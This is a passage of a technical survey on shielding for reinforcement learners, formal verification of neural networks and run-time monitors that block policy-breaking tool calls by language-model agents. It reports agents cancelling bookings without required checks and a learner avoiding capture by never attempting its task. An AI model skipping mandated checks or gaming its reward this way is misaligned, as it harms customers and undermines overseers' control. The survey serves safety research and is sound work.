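The usual starting point is *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues. Their method needs a rule and a model of the environment. The rule is a safety formula in temporal logic, which a tool translates into an automaton much like Schneider's security automata. The model is a second automaton that lists what the environment may do after each action. It can be coarse and contains no probabilities.

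The algorithm combines the two automata into a game between the learner's side and the environment. In each turn, the environment can produce any observation the model permits, and the learner's side chooses an action. The environment wins if the rule is ever broken. The algorithm then finds the winning region W, the set of positions from which the learner's side can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.

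For example, a vehicle is at distance d from a wall and has speed 0, 1 or 2. In each step it can lower its speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, and then moves toward the wall by its new speed. It crashes if d falls below 0. To find W, the algorithm starts with every state in which d is at least 0 and removes each state from which no action is sure to lead to a state still in the set. It repeats this until the set stops changing.

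The first round removes one state, d = 0 with speed 2. The vehicle hasn't crashed there, but it can only slow to speed 1, and that takes it into the wall. The second round removes nothing, since the vehicle can still brake in time from every other state. The shield then allows an action only if every state that may follow lies in W:

| Distance and speed | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
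| d = 3, speed 1 | allowed | allowed | allowed, leads to d = 1, speed 2 |
| d = 2, speed 1 | allowed | allowed | forbidden, leads to d = 0, speed 2 |
| d = 2, speed 2 | allowed | forbidden, leads to d = 0, speed 2 | not possible |
| d = 1, speed 1 | allowed | allowed | forbidden, crashes at once |

W plays the same role as the recoverable set R in the Simplex architecture, but it isn't limited to the states from which one particular fallback controller can keep the system safe.

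On the dry road, the environment can respond to each action in only one way. Suppose instead that the road is wet, and the vehicle may slide one extra unit in any step in which it moves. Then d = 1 with speed 2 is also lost, because the vehicle may travel 2 units even if it brakes to speed 1. The shield now has to forbid accelerating from speed 1 when the vehicle is less than 5 units from the wall, compared with less than 3 on the dry road.

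A rule may also depend on the past. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a learner controls the valve that fills a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The model includes only the flow rates, which are 1 to 2 liters per second in through an open valve and up to 1 liter per second out. The resulting game has 602 states. In its solution, the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 liters, a limit that nobody wrote down. It follows from the three-second rule, because the valve could let in 6 more liters before it was allowed to close.

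The learner's task is to use as little energy as possible. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way the designers don't know, but they can compute the shield without knowing it.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation of the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model permits. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if that action could lead to an unavoidable violation in some environment that fits the model. In the terms of enforcement theory, the shield is sound and as transparent as the model allows.

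### Blocking an action or correcting it

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. In a longer version of the paper, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) call these shields preemptive and post-posed. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the learner's choice if it is unsafe, so it also works with a learner that has finished training.

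When a shield replaces an action, the designer must decide what the learner records. Suppose the vehicle is at d = 2 with speed 1, the learner chooses to accelerate, and the shield keeps the speed at 1. The learner can record a penalty for accelerating there, which teaches it to avoid the action without having to crash. Or it can credit accelerating with the reward that followed, although the vehicle never accelerated. It may then come to prefer accelerating in that state, where doing so is fatal, but this does no harm while the shield is on. Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield has to stay on after training in either case, because even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

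The choice also affects how well the learner does its task. In one experiment, a robot in a grid of 15 by 9 squares had to visit colored regions in order without hitting a wall or a moving obstacle. The learner could submit either one action or a ranking of three, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe action. Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalties found the best path, while the others learned a worse one.

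### The first results

The 2018 experiments were small, and Alshiekh and colleagues report rewards over time rather than counts of violations. Computing each shield took less than seven seconds. In one experiment, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The car was still crashing without a shield at the end of training, after about 150 attempts, but with one it never crashed and the network learned faster. In the water tank, all learners reached the best policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner. In a maze modeled on Pac-Man, the shielded player cleared the maze from the first attempt onward.

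Part of the faster learning came from extra updates to the learner's estimates. When the shield in the grid experiments replaced an action, the learner updated them for at least two actions at once, and for up to four if it had submitted a ranking. An unshielded learner in the same position updated only one. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding crashes.

The 2017 version includes a test in which shielding brought no such benefit. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine collects divers and must avoid or destroy other objects. The shield enforced two rules. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface without a diver while it still had enough oxygen. The shielded learner never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield. The rules don't cover the objects that can destroy the submarine, so a learner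 could satisfy both and still lose the game.

### When the model is wrong

The guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. Suppose a shield computed for the dry road is used on the wet one. At d = 3 with speed 1, it allows the vehicle to accelerate, which leads to d = 1 with speed 2. It then forces the vehicle to brake. Both decisions are correct for the dry road, but on the wet road the vehicle slides into the wall.

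Alshiekh and colleagues' construction also counts the game as won for the learner's side whenever the environment does something the model excludes, since nobody can plan against an environment that may do anything. The shield then no longer needs to block any action. Taken literally, this means that one unexpected slide far from the wall would end the protection for the rest of the run.

How accurate a shield's model must be depends on the kind of requirement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about models that contain no probabilities, only a list of possible transitions. If the requirement is only to avoid bad states, the list may include transitions that never occur, as long as it includes all the real ones, but if the agent must also reach a goal, the list must be exactly right.

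If the vehicle's model includes sliding but the road is dry, the only harm is that the shield brakes earlier than it needs to. But suppose the vehicle must also reach a destination, and the model wrongly lists an exit from a dead-end street. A shield meant to keep the destination reachable will then let the vehicle drive into that street. Prohibitions therefore have an advantage when designers are unsure about the environment, because the guarantee still holds if the model lists too many possibilities.

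However, each added possibility may lead the shield to block more actions. If the wet road could make the brakes fail completely for any number of steps in a row, the only safe policy would be never to move.

### Rules that allow some risk

In an environment with random events, an absolute prohibition can rule out nearly everything. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a robot that has to cross slippery ground next to lava and slips sideways with probability 0.1. If any slip could end in lava, an absolute shield would forbid the crossing. To avoid this problem, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that keep the rule with high probability by blocking decisions whose calculated risk is too high. In tests on Pac-Man and simulated service robots, learners with these shields needed orders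 of magnitude fewer training episodes (attempts at the task).

Small risks in each decision can add up to a large total risk. Suppose a shield permits any action that leaves at least a 99% chance of staying safe, and the learner takes the full 1% risk a hundred times. Its chance of staying safe throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this type of shield because it is easier to compute. They acknowledge that it ignores the risk already taken and that the learner may reach a state where no action meets the limit. The shield then allows only the safest action and those nearly as safe.

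The alternative is to give the learner a budget for the whole run. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) makes the remaining safety budget part of the state that the learner observes. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) also track a budget y, the probability of a violation that is still permissible. Each possible next state s′ gets a new budget v(s′), which must be at least the risk that remains there under the best policy. The shield allows an action only if

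E[v(s′)] ≤ y

where E is the average over the next states, weighted by their probabilities. The learner can therefore spend its budget on one risky action or spread it over many, but the total never exceeds the starting value.

### Probabilities estimated from data

These calculations need the actual probabilities, which designers seldom know. Designers can estimate them from trials, but the estimates may be wrong. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured the effect of such errors.

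Suppose a robot's risk of falling must not exceed 10%. An action may make it slip onto a ledge, from which even the best policy falls 30% of the time. If it doesn't slip, it is out of danger. If the probability of slipping is x, the risk of falling is 0.3x, so the shield should allow the action only if x is at most one third. Suppose x is actually 40%, which makes the risk 12%. In ten trials, the robot has about a 38% chance of slipping three times or fewer. A shield that treats the observed frequency as the true probability would then allow an action that it should block.

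A robust shield assumes the worst value in a plausible range. If the robot slips twice in ten trials, the standard 95% confidence interval for the slip probability x runs from 2.5% to 55.6%. The worst-case risk is about 17%, so the shield blocks the action. If the robot slips 200 times in 1,000 trials, the upper end of the interval is 22.6%, the worst-case risk is 6.8%, and the shield allows the action. So if x is really 20%, the shield blocks an acceptable action until there is enough data.

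Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two approaches on media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, using two versions of each task. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action, then trained the learner under the resulting shield. With small and moderate samples, shields that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often missed the required safety level, even though the learners often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the required level at every sample size for which they could be computed. Learners under the robust shields earned less when samples were few, but came close to the results of a shield with the true probabilities as the number of samples grew.

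In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and the results average three training runs. That is enough to reveal a shield that fails often, but not to confirm a low rate of violations. The main support for the robust shields is a theorem that the rule holds with at least the required probability if the true probabilities lie inside the estimated ranges. In the experiments, those ranges had a confidence level of 95%.

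Data alone can't establish that a transition is impossible, because a thousand trials without a slip are compatible with one slip in every ten thousand. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore have to assume either that the possible transitions are known, or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability.

Their samples also come from a simulator, where trying every action in every state harms nobody. A robot that collects data in the real world needs protection while it does so. Brorholt and colleagues address this by updating the shield during training. They assume that the possible transitions are known and estimate their probabilities from what the learner does.

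A cautious shield can prevent the learner from collecting the data that would justify relaxing it. In Brorholt and colleagues' example, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, so if the true probability is 12%, the learner never finds out. An optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows the action, but the true probability may be 28%. With this method, unlike the absolute shields of 2018, designers must decide how much safety to give up during training in order to learn more.

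### When the learner can't see the whole state

A shield also needs the current state as input. In the Seaquest experiment, the learner received only the screen images, but the shield took the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. Outside a simulator, the system would have to estimate these values, and an error could make the shield fail. If a sensor reports that the vehicle is 3 units from the wall when it is only 2, the shield allows it to accelerate into a lost state.

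If designers know how imprecise the sensor is, they can include the imprecision in the model. The shield then tracks every state that fits the observations so far and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. For example, if the vehicle has speed 1 and may be 2 or 3 units from the wall, the shield forbids accelerating because it would be safe at 3 units but not at 2.

Carr and colleagues tested this method on six tasks in small grids. In one, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of energy while receiving only noisy information about its position and battery. That task has 270 states, and another, in which the learner must escape a faster robot, has 4,232. Computing each shield took no more than a few minutes. The shielded learners never broke a rule during or after training.

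Learners without a shield still broke the rules when given the set of possible states, although this information sometimes helped them tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Knowing where the vehicle may be doesn't by itself show which actions lead to a wall.

These zero counts depend on a correct description of the sensors. Carr and colleagues computed the shields from models with the right transitions and observations, so the experiments don't measure how many violations a wrong reading would cause. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) handles noisy sensors by using their readings to make the learner's policy safer, rather than classifying each action as safe or unsafe. It balances safety against reward, which is a weaker guarantee than prohibiting unsafe actions.

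### What remains when the shield is removed

Carr and colleagues also counted violations after switching the shield off, to see whether the learner had picked up the rule. They tried switching it off suddenly and also gradually lowering the probability that it acted from 1 to 0. The table gives total violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks, for one common learning algorithm. An episode can contain at most one violation.

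| Shield during training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the learner broke a rule in 63% of the training episodes. The overall rate was lower when the shield was suddenly switched off, but that rate includes the episodes under the shield. If the shield was on for the first 1,000 episodes, as in the reward curves that Carr and colleagues show, all 1,867 violations fell in the other 4,000, a rate of 47%. Training under the shield had taught the learner little about what to avoid. This makes sense because the shield had removed unsafe actions from the learner's choices, so it had never tried them and had not learned to give them a low value.

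The gradual switch-off worked far better because the learner occasionally took an unsafe action and was penalized, while the shield still prevented most of the others. The learner needed some violations to learn from, but only a few. The five violations after learning are more informative than the 27 during it, since the shield was still partly on for some of the training, and they also show that safety was no longer guaranteed.

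Gradually switching off the shield is therefore useful where a violation is harmful but tolerable, for example if the shield is too cautious for everyday use. Where no violation is acceptable, Carr and colleagues' results support the earlier advice to leave the shield on.

### Safe learners that don't do their task

In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the learner has to cross a grid patrolled by robots. It loses 1 point per step and 1,000 points if a robot catches it, and it gains 1,000 for reaching the opposite corner. Without a shield, it learned to stay in a corner that the robots never visit, which satisfies the prohibition on being caught but doesn't complete the task. It lost 100 points per episode this way, while the best policy earns 991.

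Shields can help here by making exploration less risky. In a maze full of traps, a learner acting at random hit a trap after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it couldn't hit a trap and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it had successful episodes to learn from.

But a shield doesn't lead the learner toward the goal. In the task with the faster robot, random actions reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and in only 8% with one. The trained learner did only slightly better with the shield, which seldom intervened. When it did intervene, it often prevented collisions that were very unlikely anyway.

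Carr and colleagues can guarantee a little more if the shield also keeps the learner out of dead ends. A learner that keeps trying every allowed action will then reach the goal eventually, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. The shield only keeps the goal reachable, and whether the learner reaches it depends on how the learner behaves.

### What people still had to specify

Using a shield doesn't require a complete specification of correct behavior, but it takes more than writing a prohibition. In each of these experiments, researchers supplied a rule, some knowledge of the environment, a way to read the state and a reward:

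| Experiment | Rule | Knowledge of the environment | What the shield observes | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | no overflow, never dry, valve changes at least 3 seconds apart | limits on inflow and outflow | water level and valve | energy use |
| Seaquest | two rules about surfacing | how depth, oxygen and divers relate to the rules | exact values from the simulator | game score |
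| Carr and colleagues | avoid certain states, stay able to reach the goal | all possible transitions and observations | incomplete observations | reaching the goal, and in some tasks the time taken |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | a safety formula and a maximum probability of violation | samples, plus the possible transitions or their minimum probability | the parts of the state that matter for the rule | performance in each task |

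The rule was usually the shortest item. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state, because without a model there is no way to determine which actions to block. The model can leave out much, as the water tank shows, but it must cover everything that could cause a violation.

Software can now do some of this work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a single command translates a simulated grid world into a model that the user never has to look at. The user writes only a short formula, such as one for the lowest possible probability that the robot ever touches lava. This works because the simulator already describes the robot's world completely. Most of the effort would remain for a real vehicle, because no such description exists for a street.

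The reward still defines the task. It is easier to write than a full specification because it only has to score what the learner does, but learners may respond to it in unexpected ways. When Carr and colleagues gave rewards more often to guide the learner, it learned faster at first but could end up with a worse policy, and without a shield it seemed to take more risks. If the model and the state reading are right, a shield keeps the learner from breaking the stated rule even when the reward is badly chosen. Such a reward can still produce a vehicle that avoids the wall but doesn't reach its destination.

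## Verifying neural networks with and without a formal property

A shield checks a learner's actions without examining the neural network that chooses them. Verification tools examine the network itself and try to prove that it meets a requirement for every input in a stated range. Someone has to write the requirement down first. That is feasible for a network that steers an aircraft around other aircraft, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but not for one that detects pedestrians in camera images, because nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

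### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes close. Its designers first stored the advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tests a new verification method on these prototype networks.

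Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs and computes a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft:

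| Input | Limits |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | at least 3.10 radians, almost exactly opposite |
| Aircraft's own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

Within these limits, the score for "clear of conflict" must never be the lowest. With B for the set of inputs in the table and f_k(x) for the score of advisory k on input x, the property is

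∀x ∈ B : ∃k : f_k(x) < f_clear(x)

Requiring every advisory during a flight to meet this condition gives a narrow safety property that doesn't rule out collisions. The two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second unless they are at different altitudes. A strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second. A network could therefore satisfy the property and still produce every turn advisory too late. A network that always outputs "strong left" would also satisfy it, but would violate another of the ten properties, which requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

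### How a verifier searches for a violation

Each node in these networks adds up weighted values from the preceding layer and replaces a negative sum with 0. This replacement is the only nonlinear step, so if the sign of every sum were fixed, a tool could treat the network as a set of linear equations and quickly determine whether a violation exists. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

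A network with one input x and two nodes shows how verifiers avoid most of this work:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The tool searches for an input that violates it. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, the second node is 0 and y = x. If x ≤ 0, the first node is 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds. If the property had limited y to 0.4, the search would have found a violation such as x = 0.5, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

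Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, delays splitting. It starts with values that violate some of the constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. To find an input with y ≥ 0.5, for example, it sets y to 0.5, then the first node's output to 0.5, then that node's sum, and finally x. It splits on a node only after five repairs at that node. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the nodes often determined the signs of all the others.

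### Results in 2017 and 2026

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on 5:

| Situation and requirement | Networks | Result | Hours for the networks with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
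| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 8 |
| Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly than the aircraft: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 3.5 |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| Four further properties | 1 each | all proved | 89 in total |

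The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the property had ruled this out. The violation in the sixth row was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The table made it easier to tell a fault in the network from a fault in the property, and most learned systems have no such reference.

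These tools have improved since, as their yearly competition shows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes 13 tools from 11 teams, up from the 8 teams reported a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The 2026 tools were tested on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem. Reluplex, on older hardware, had needed almost three hours per network for the first property in the table.

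An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because some problems for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, have about 70,000 parameters. Their developers reduced the number of layers to make verification possible.

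A verifier may also have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some of its problems have known answers or hidden violations that expose false proofs. These checks matter more now that an AI coding assistant has written most of the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months. Rounding can also cause errors. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues don't claim that its results are strictly guaranteed.

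### Small changes to an image

Since nobody can write a formula for "pedestrian", researchers often verify that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. Take an image x, written as a list of pixel values, and a small number δ. A network f is locally robust at x if

∀x′ : ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

where ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest difference between corresponding values. A verifier can search this neighborhood in the same way as a range of distances and speeds. Katz and colleagues also tried the definition on an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs. At one of them, the advisory stayed the same within δ = 0.025 but not within 0.05. At another it stayed the same even within 0.1, but proving this took four hours, compared with six seconds for 0.01.

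A change of advisory isn't necessarily a fault. If the intruder is near the border between positions that call for a left turn and positions that call for a right turn, a small change in its position should change the advisory.

A network can also be locally robust where its answer is wrong, because the definition compares the network's answers only with one another. A network that labels a photograph of a pedestrian "empty road" is locally robust at that photograph if it gives every image in the neighborhood the same label. A network that labels every image "empty road" is locally robust everywhere, much as a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties.

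For photographs that people have labeled, researchers can close this gap by requiring the network to give the correct label throughout the neighborhood. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one network labeled 83.5% of the test images correctly. When each color value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, the verifier could prove that the network gave the correct label throughout the neighborhood for 66% of the images. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across six networks, 5% of the 60,000 checks had no result after 1,000 seconds.

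These proofs cover only images close to the labeled ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values with 256 levels each. If each value may go up or down by one level, the neighborhood of a labeled image contains up to 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, out of about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. A slight camera movement can change many values by far more than one level, so a new picture of the same scene is usually outside the neighborhood. Engineers therefore can't infer from proofs about ten thousand photographs what the network will output for the next frame from a car's camera.

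Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which requires any two nearby inputs to produce similar scores. This is a hyperproperty because it compares two runs of the network, and they could prove it only for small networks. Proving it would not show that the network's answers are right either.

### Errors that people can recognize

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, let an attacker use any input, not only those in the neighborhood of a given example, and let people decide what counts as an error. The network fails if it gives a confident wrong answer on an input that people find unambiguous. The attacker may alter pixels, rotate a picture or try photographs until the network gets one wrong.

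"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" proposed a contest with a deliberately easy task, deciding whether an image shows a bird or a bicycle. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains, and they publish its code and parameters. Attackers may then submit any image. An attack succeeds if all the human judges agree that the image clearly shows one of the two and the model gives the other answer. A single success breaks the defense. The first defense to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize money.

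A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so a defense must also label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. It may abstain on any other image, including everything the attackers submit.

The judges replace the missing formula, and they could do the same for text that people recognize as unacceptable but can't define. However, a verifier can't search for violations of a requirement that depends on what people would say about images they haven't seen. A monitor in a car can't enforce it either, because no judges review each frame. Surviving for 90 days would show only that the attackers had failed so far. The definition also leaves out ambiguous images, such as a half-hidden pedestrian at dusk, on which an error can be just as dangerous, and a car still has to act when its classifier abstains.

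Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that shifts and rotates images. The main contest was to begin once defenses could withstand all three. No results from the main contest appear to have been published, so it provides no evidence that any network can meet this standard.

### Collisions instead of misclassifications

A misclassified image is harmful only if it leads the vehicle to do something dangerous. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, therefore apply the specification to the vehicle as a whole. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) summarizes the idea by calling an input adversarial if it makes the system violate its specification.

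Their example is an automatic emergency brake that relies on a camera and a neural network to detect obstacles. The car must always stay at least 2 meters from the obstacle:

G₍₀,T₎ (‖x_ego − x_obs‖ ≥ 2)

Here x_ego and x_obs are the positions of the car and the obstacle, and G₍₀,T₎ means "at all times from 0 to T". The formula is a short safety property with no terms for pixels, and it can hold despite many misclassifications.

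To find the situations where the classifier matters, Dreossi and colleagues first analyze the vehicle with two imaginary classifiers, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. A car that needs 40 meters to stop has to start braking at least 42 meters from a stationary obstacle. If the obstacle falls onto the road 30 meters ahead, the car breaks the rule even with a perfect classifier. A car that turns off before it reaches the obstacle is safe even if its classifier is always wrong. The classifier matters only where the two analyses give different results.

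A second tool generates images of those situations and looks for misclassifications. The researchers then check whether each misclassification leads to a violation. If the network misses the obstacle at 80 meters but detects it at 60, the car still stops in time, but if it detects the obstacle only at 35 meters, the car gets too close.

The method may overlook some dangerous situations, because a classifier that is always wrong isn't necessarily the most dangerous one. If that classifier reports obstacles on an empty road, the car may stop long before it reaches a real obstacle. A classifier that makes mistakes only near the obstacle could cause a collision in the same situation.

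In one test, Dreossi and colleagues used a standard network, Inception-v3, to classify synthetic images in which they varied the brightness and another vehicle's position. The network failed to recognize one vehicle that was too far away to be a hazard. It also misclassified an image of a vehicle that was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to cause a violation.

Dreossi and colleagues also ran an experiment in a driving simulator. They trained a network on 1,000 road images to detect cows, and it reached 95% accuracy on test images. The car braked whenever the network reported a cow. They searched for orientations, sideways positions and colors of the cow that led to a collision, and found some. They then added misclassified images to the training data and retrained the network in two ways. Both versions reached about 92% accuracy, but with either one the car still hit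 the cow in a configuration chosen to cause a collision. The car was moving more slowly when it hit the cow than before, because the network detected the cow earlier. Accuracy on test images would not have revealed this improvement or the continued collisions.

Another training method penalized only high-confidence errors. In one setting, accuracy on images that the original network had misclassified rose from 11% to 89%, but accuracy on the ordinary test images fell from 69% to 50%, which is no better than guessing if half of those images show cows. Dreossi and colleagues call the result very preliminary.

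### The model of the world behind the formula

The 2-meter rule is easy to check in a simulator because the simulator has the cow's exact position. A real car has to estimate that position from its camera, so a monitor for the rule could fail for the same reason as the brake. A shield can fail in a similar way when its reading of the state is wrong.

The search for collisions also requires models of the car, its brakes and its controller, a description of where obstacles can appear, and a way to turn each situation into a camera image. It can find only failures that these models can produce. If the simulator has no fog or no cows lying down, the search will not show how the network handles them. Because the search tests only a sample of situations, finding no collision doesn't prove that none can occur.

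Sasaki (2026) explains that VNN-COMP focuses on neural networks alone, while another competition covers systems whose behavior depends on a network over time. Proving properties of such a system, for example a vehicle with a network in its control loop, is harder because each output affects the inputs that follow.

For images, a few benchmarks in the 2026 competition replace the simulator with a second neural network. Ladner and colleagues describe one in which a generator creates a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle and four values that control the surroundings. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. A verifier can treat the two as a single network with five inputs and try to prove that the estimate is close to the true distance for every input in a small range. This gives perception a formal property much like those of ACAS Xu.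 A proof covers every image the generator can create from inputs in that range, but not real street scenes that the generator can't create.

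## Experiments with run-time rules for language-model agents

No formula defines a helpful reply to a customer, just as none defines a pedestrian in an image, but many language models now do more than write replies. A tool-using agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the conversation, such as an airline's reservation database. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, software runs the tool, and the model receives the result and generates its next reply or tool call. Unlike a free-text reply, each tool call has a fixed form that a monitor can check against a rule.

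### A rule over tool calls

An airline's policy may say that the agent must check that the customer hasn't flown any of a reservation's flights before cancelling it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, turn such policies into formulas about the agent's trace, which here is the list of its tool calls with their arguments and results. In simplified form, the rule is

∀c ∈ Cancel : ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown : c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

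where c′ ≺ c means that c′ came before c. Every cancellation must follow a check of the same reservation, and the check must have found no flown flights. This is a safety property, because a later check can't repair a cancellation that has gone through. The monitor can also block the cancellation itself, so the rule is of the kind that Schneider's theorem allows a monitor to enforce.

The monitor adds each proposed call to the trace so far and evaluates the rule on the result. If the rule fails, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason. He and colleagues give this example:

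| Step | The agent proposes | The monitor | Calls that have taken effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up reservation RES123 | allows it | lookup |
| 2 | cancel RES123 | blocks it, because the trace contains no check | lookup |
| 3 | check RES123 for flown flights | allows it, and the check finds none | lookup, check |
| 4 | cancel RES123 | allows it | lookup, check, cancellation |

If the check had found a flown flight, the monitor would have blocked the cancellation again in step 4.

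The rule requires the agent to check whether the customer has already flown before canceling a booking. An agent that cancels without checking breaks the rule even if the customer hasn't flown. Many violations in these experiments are of this kind, so they show that an agent skipped a precaution but not that it harmed anyone.

Most of the experiments use τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, in which the agent serves customers of a simulated airline or shop. A second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state, so an agent can get full credit for a cancellation that it never checked.

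### Conformance and safe success

Because the benchmark's score ignores such violations, researchers report two further measures. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of the stated rules, so on its own it would favor an agent that does nothing. The safe success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking any rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, treats the safe success rate as the main measure of whether enforcement works.

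The safe success rate also can't be calculated from conformance and ordinary success. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini without a monitor completed 48% of the airline tasks and broke no rule in 64%. The safe success rate could therefore have been anywhere from 12% to 48%, and it was actually 34%.

### When the verifier is a language model

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied how these measures change when a second check is placed between the agent and its tools. They ran each of 165 τ-bench tasks three times for every combination of two small models and three designs, for a total of 2,970 episodes. In the first design, every tool call runs immediately. In the second, Triad, the same model plays three roles. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the tool call, and a verifier approves or rejects it. In the third, Triad-Safety, the verifier's instructions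 also contain the policy's rules.

A script then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing data before establishing who the customer is, making an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit confirmation, and using made-up identifiers. The table gives the percentage of success and, after the slash, the percentage of safe success.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | Triad | Triad-Safety |
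|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

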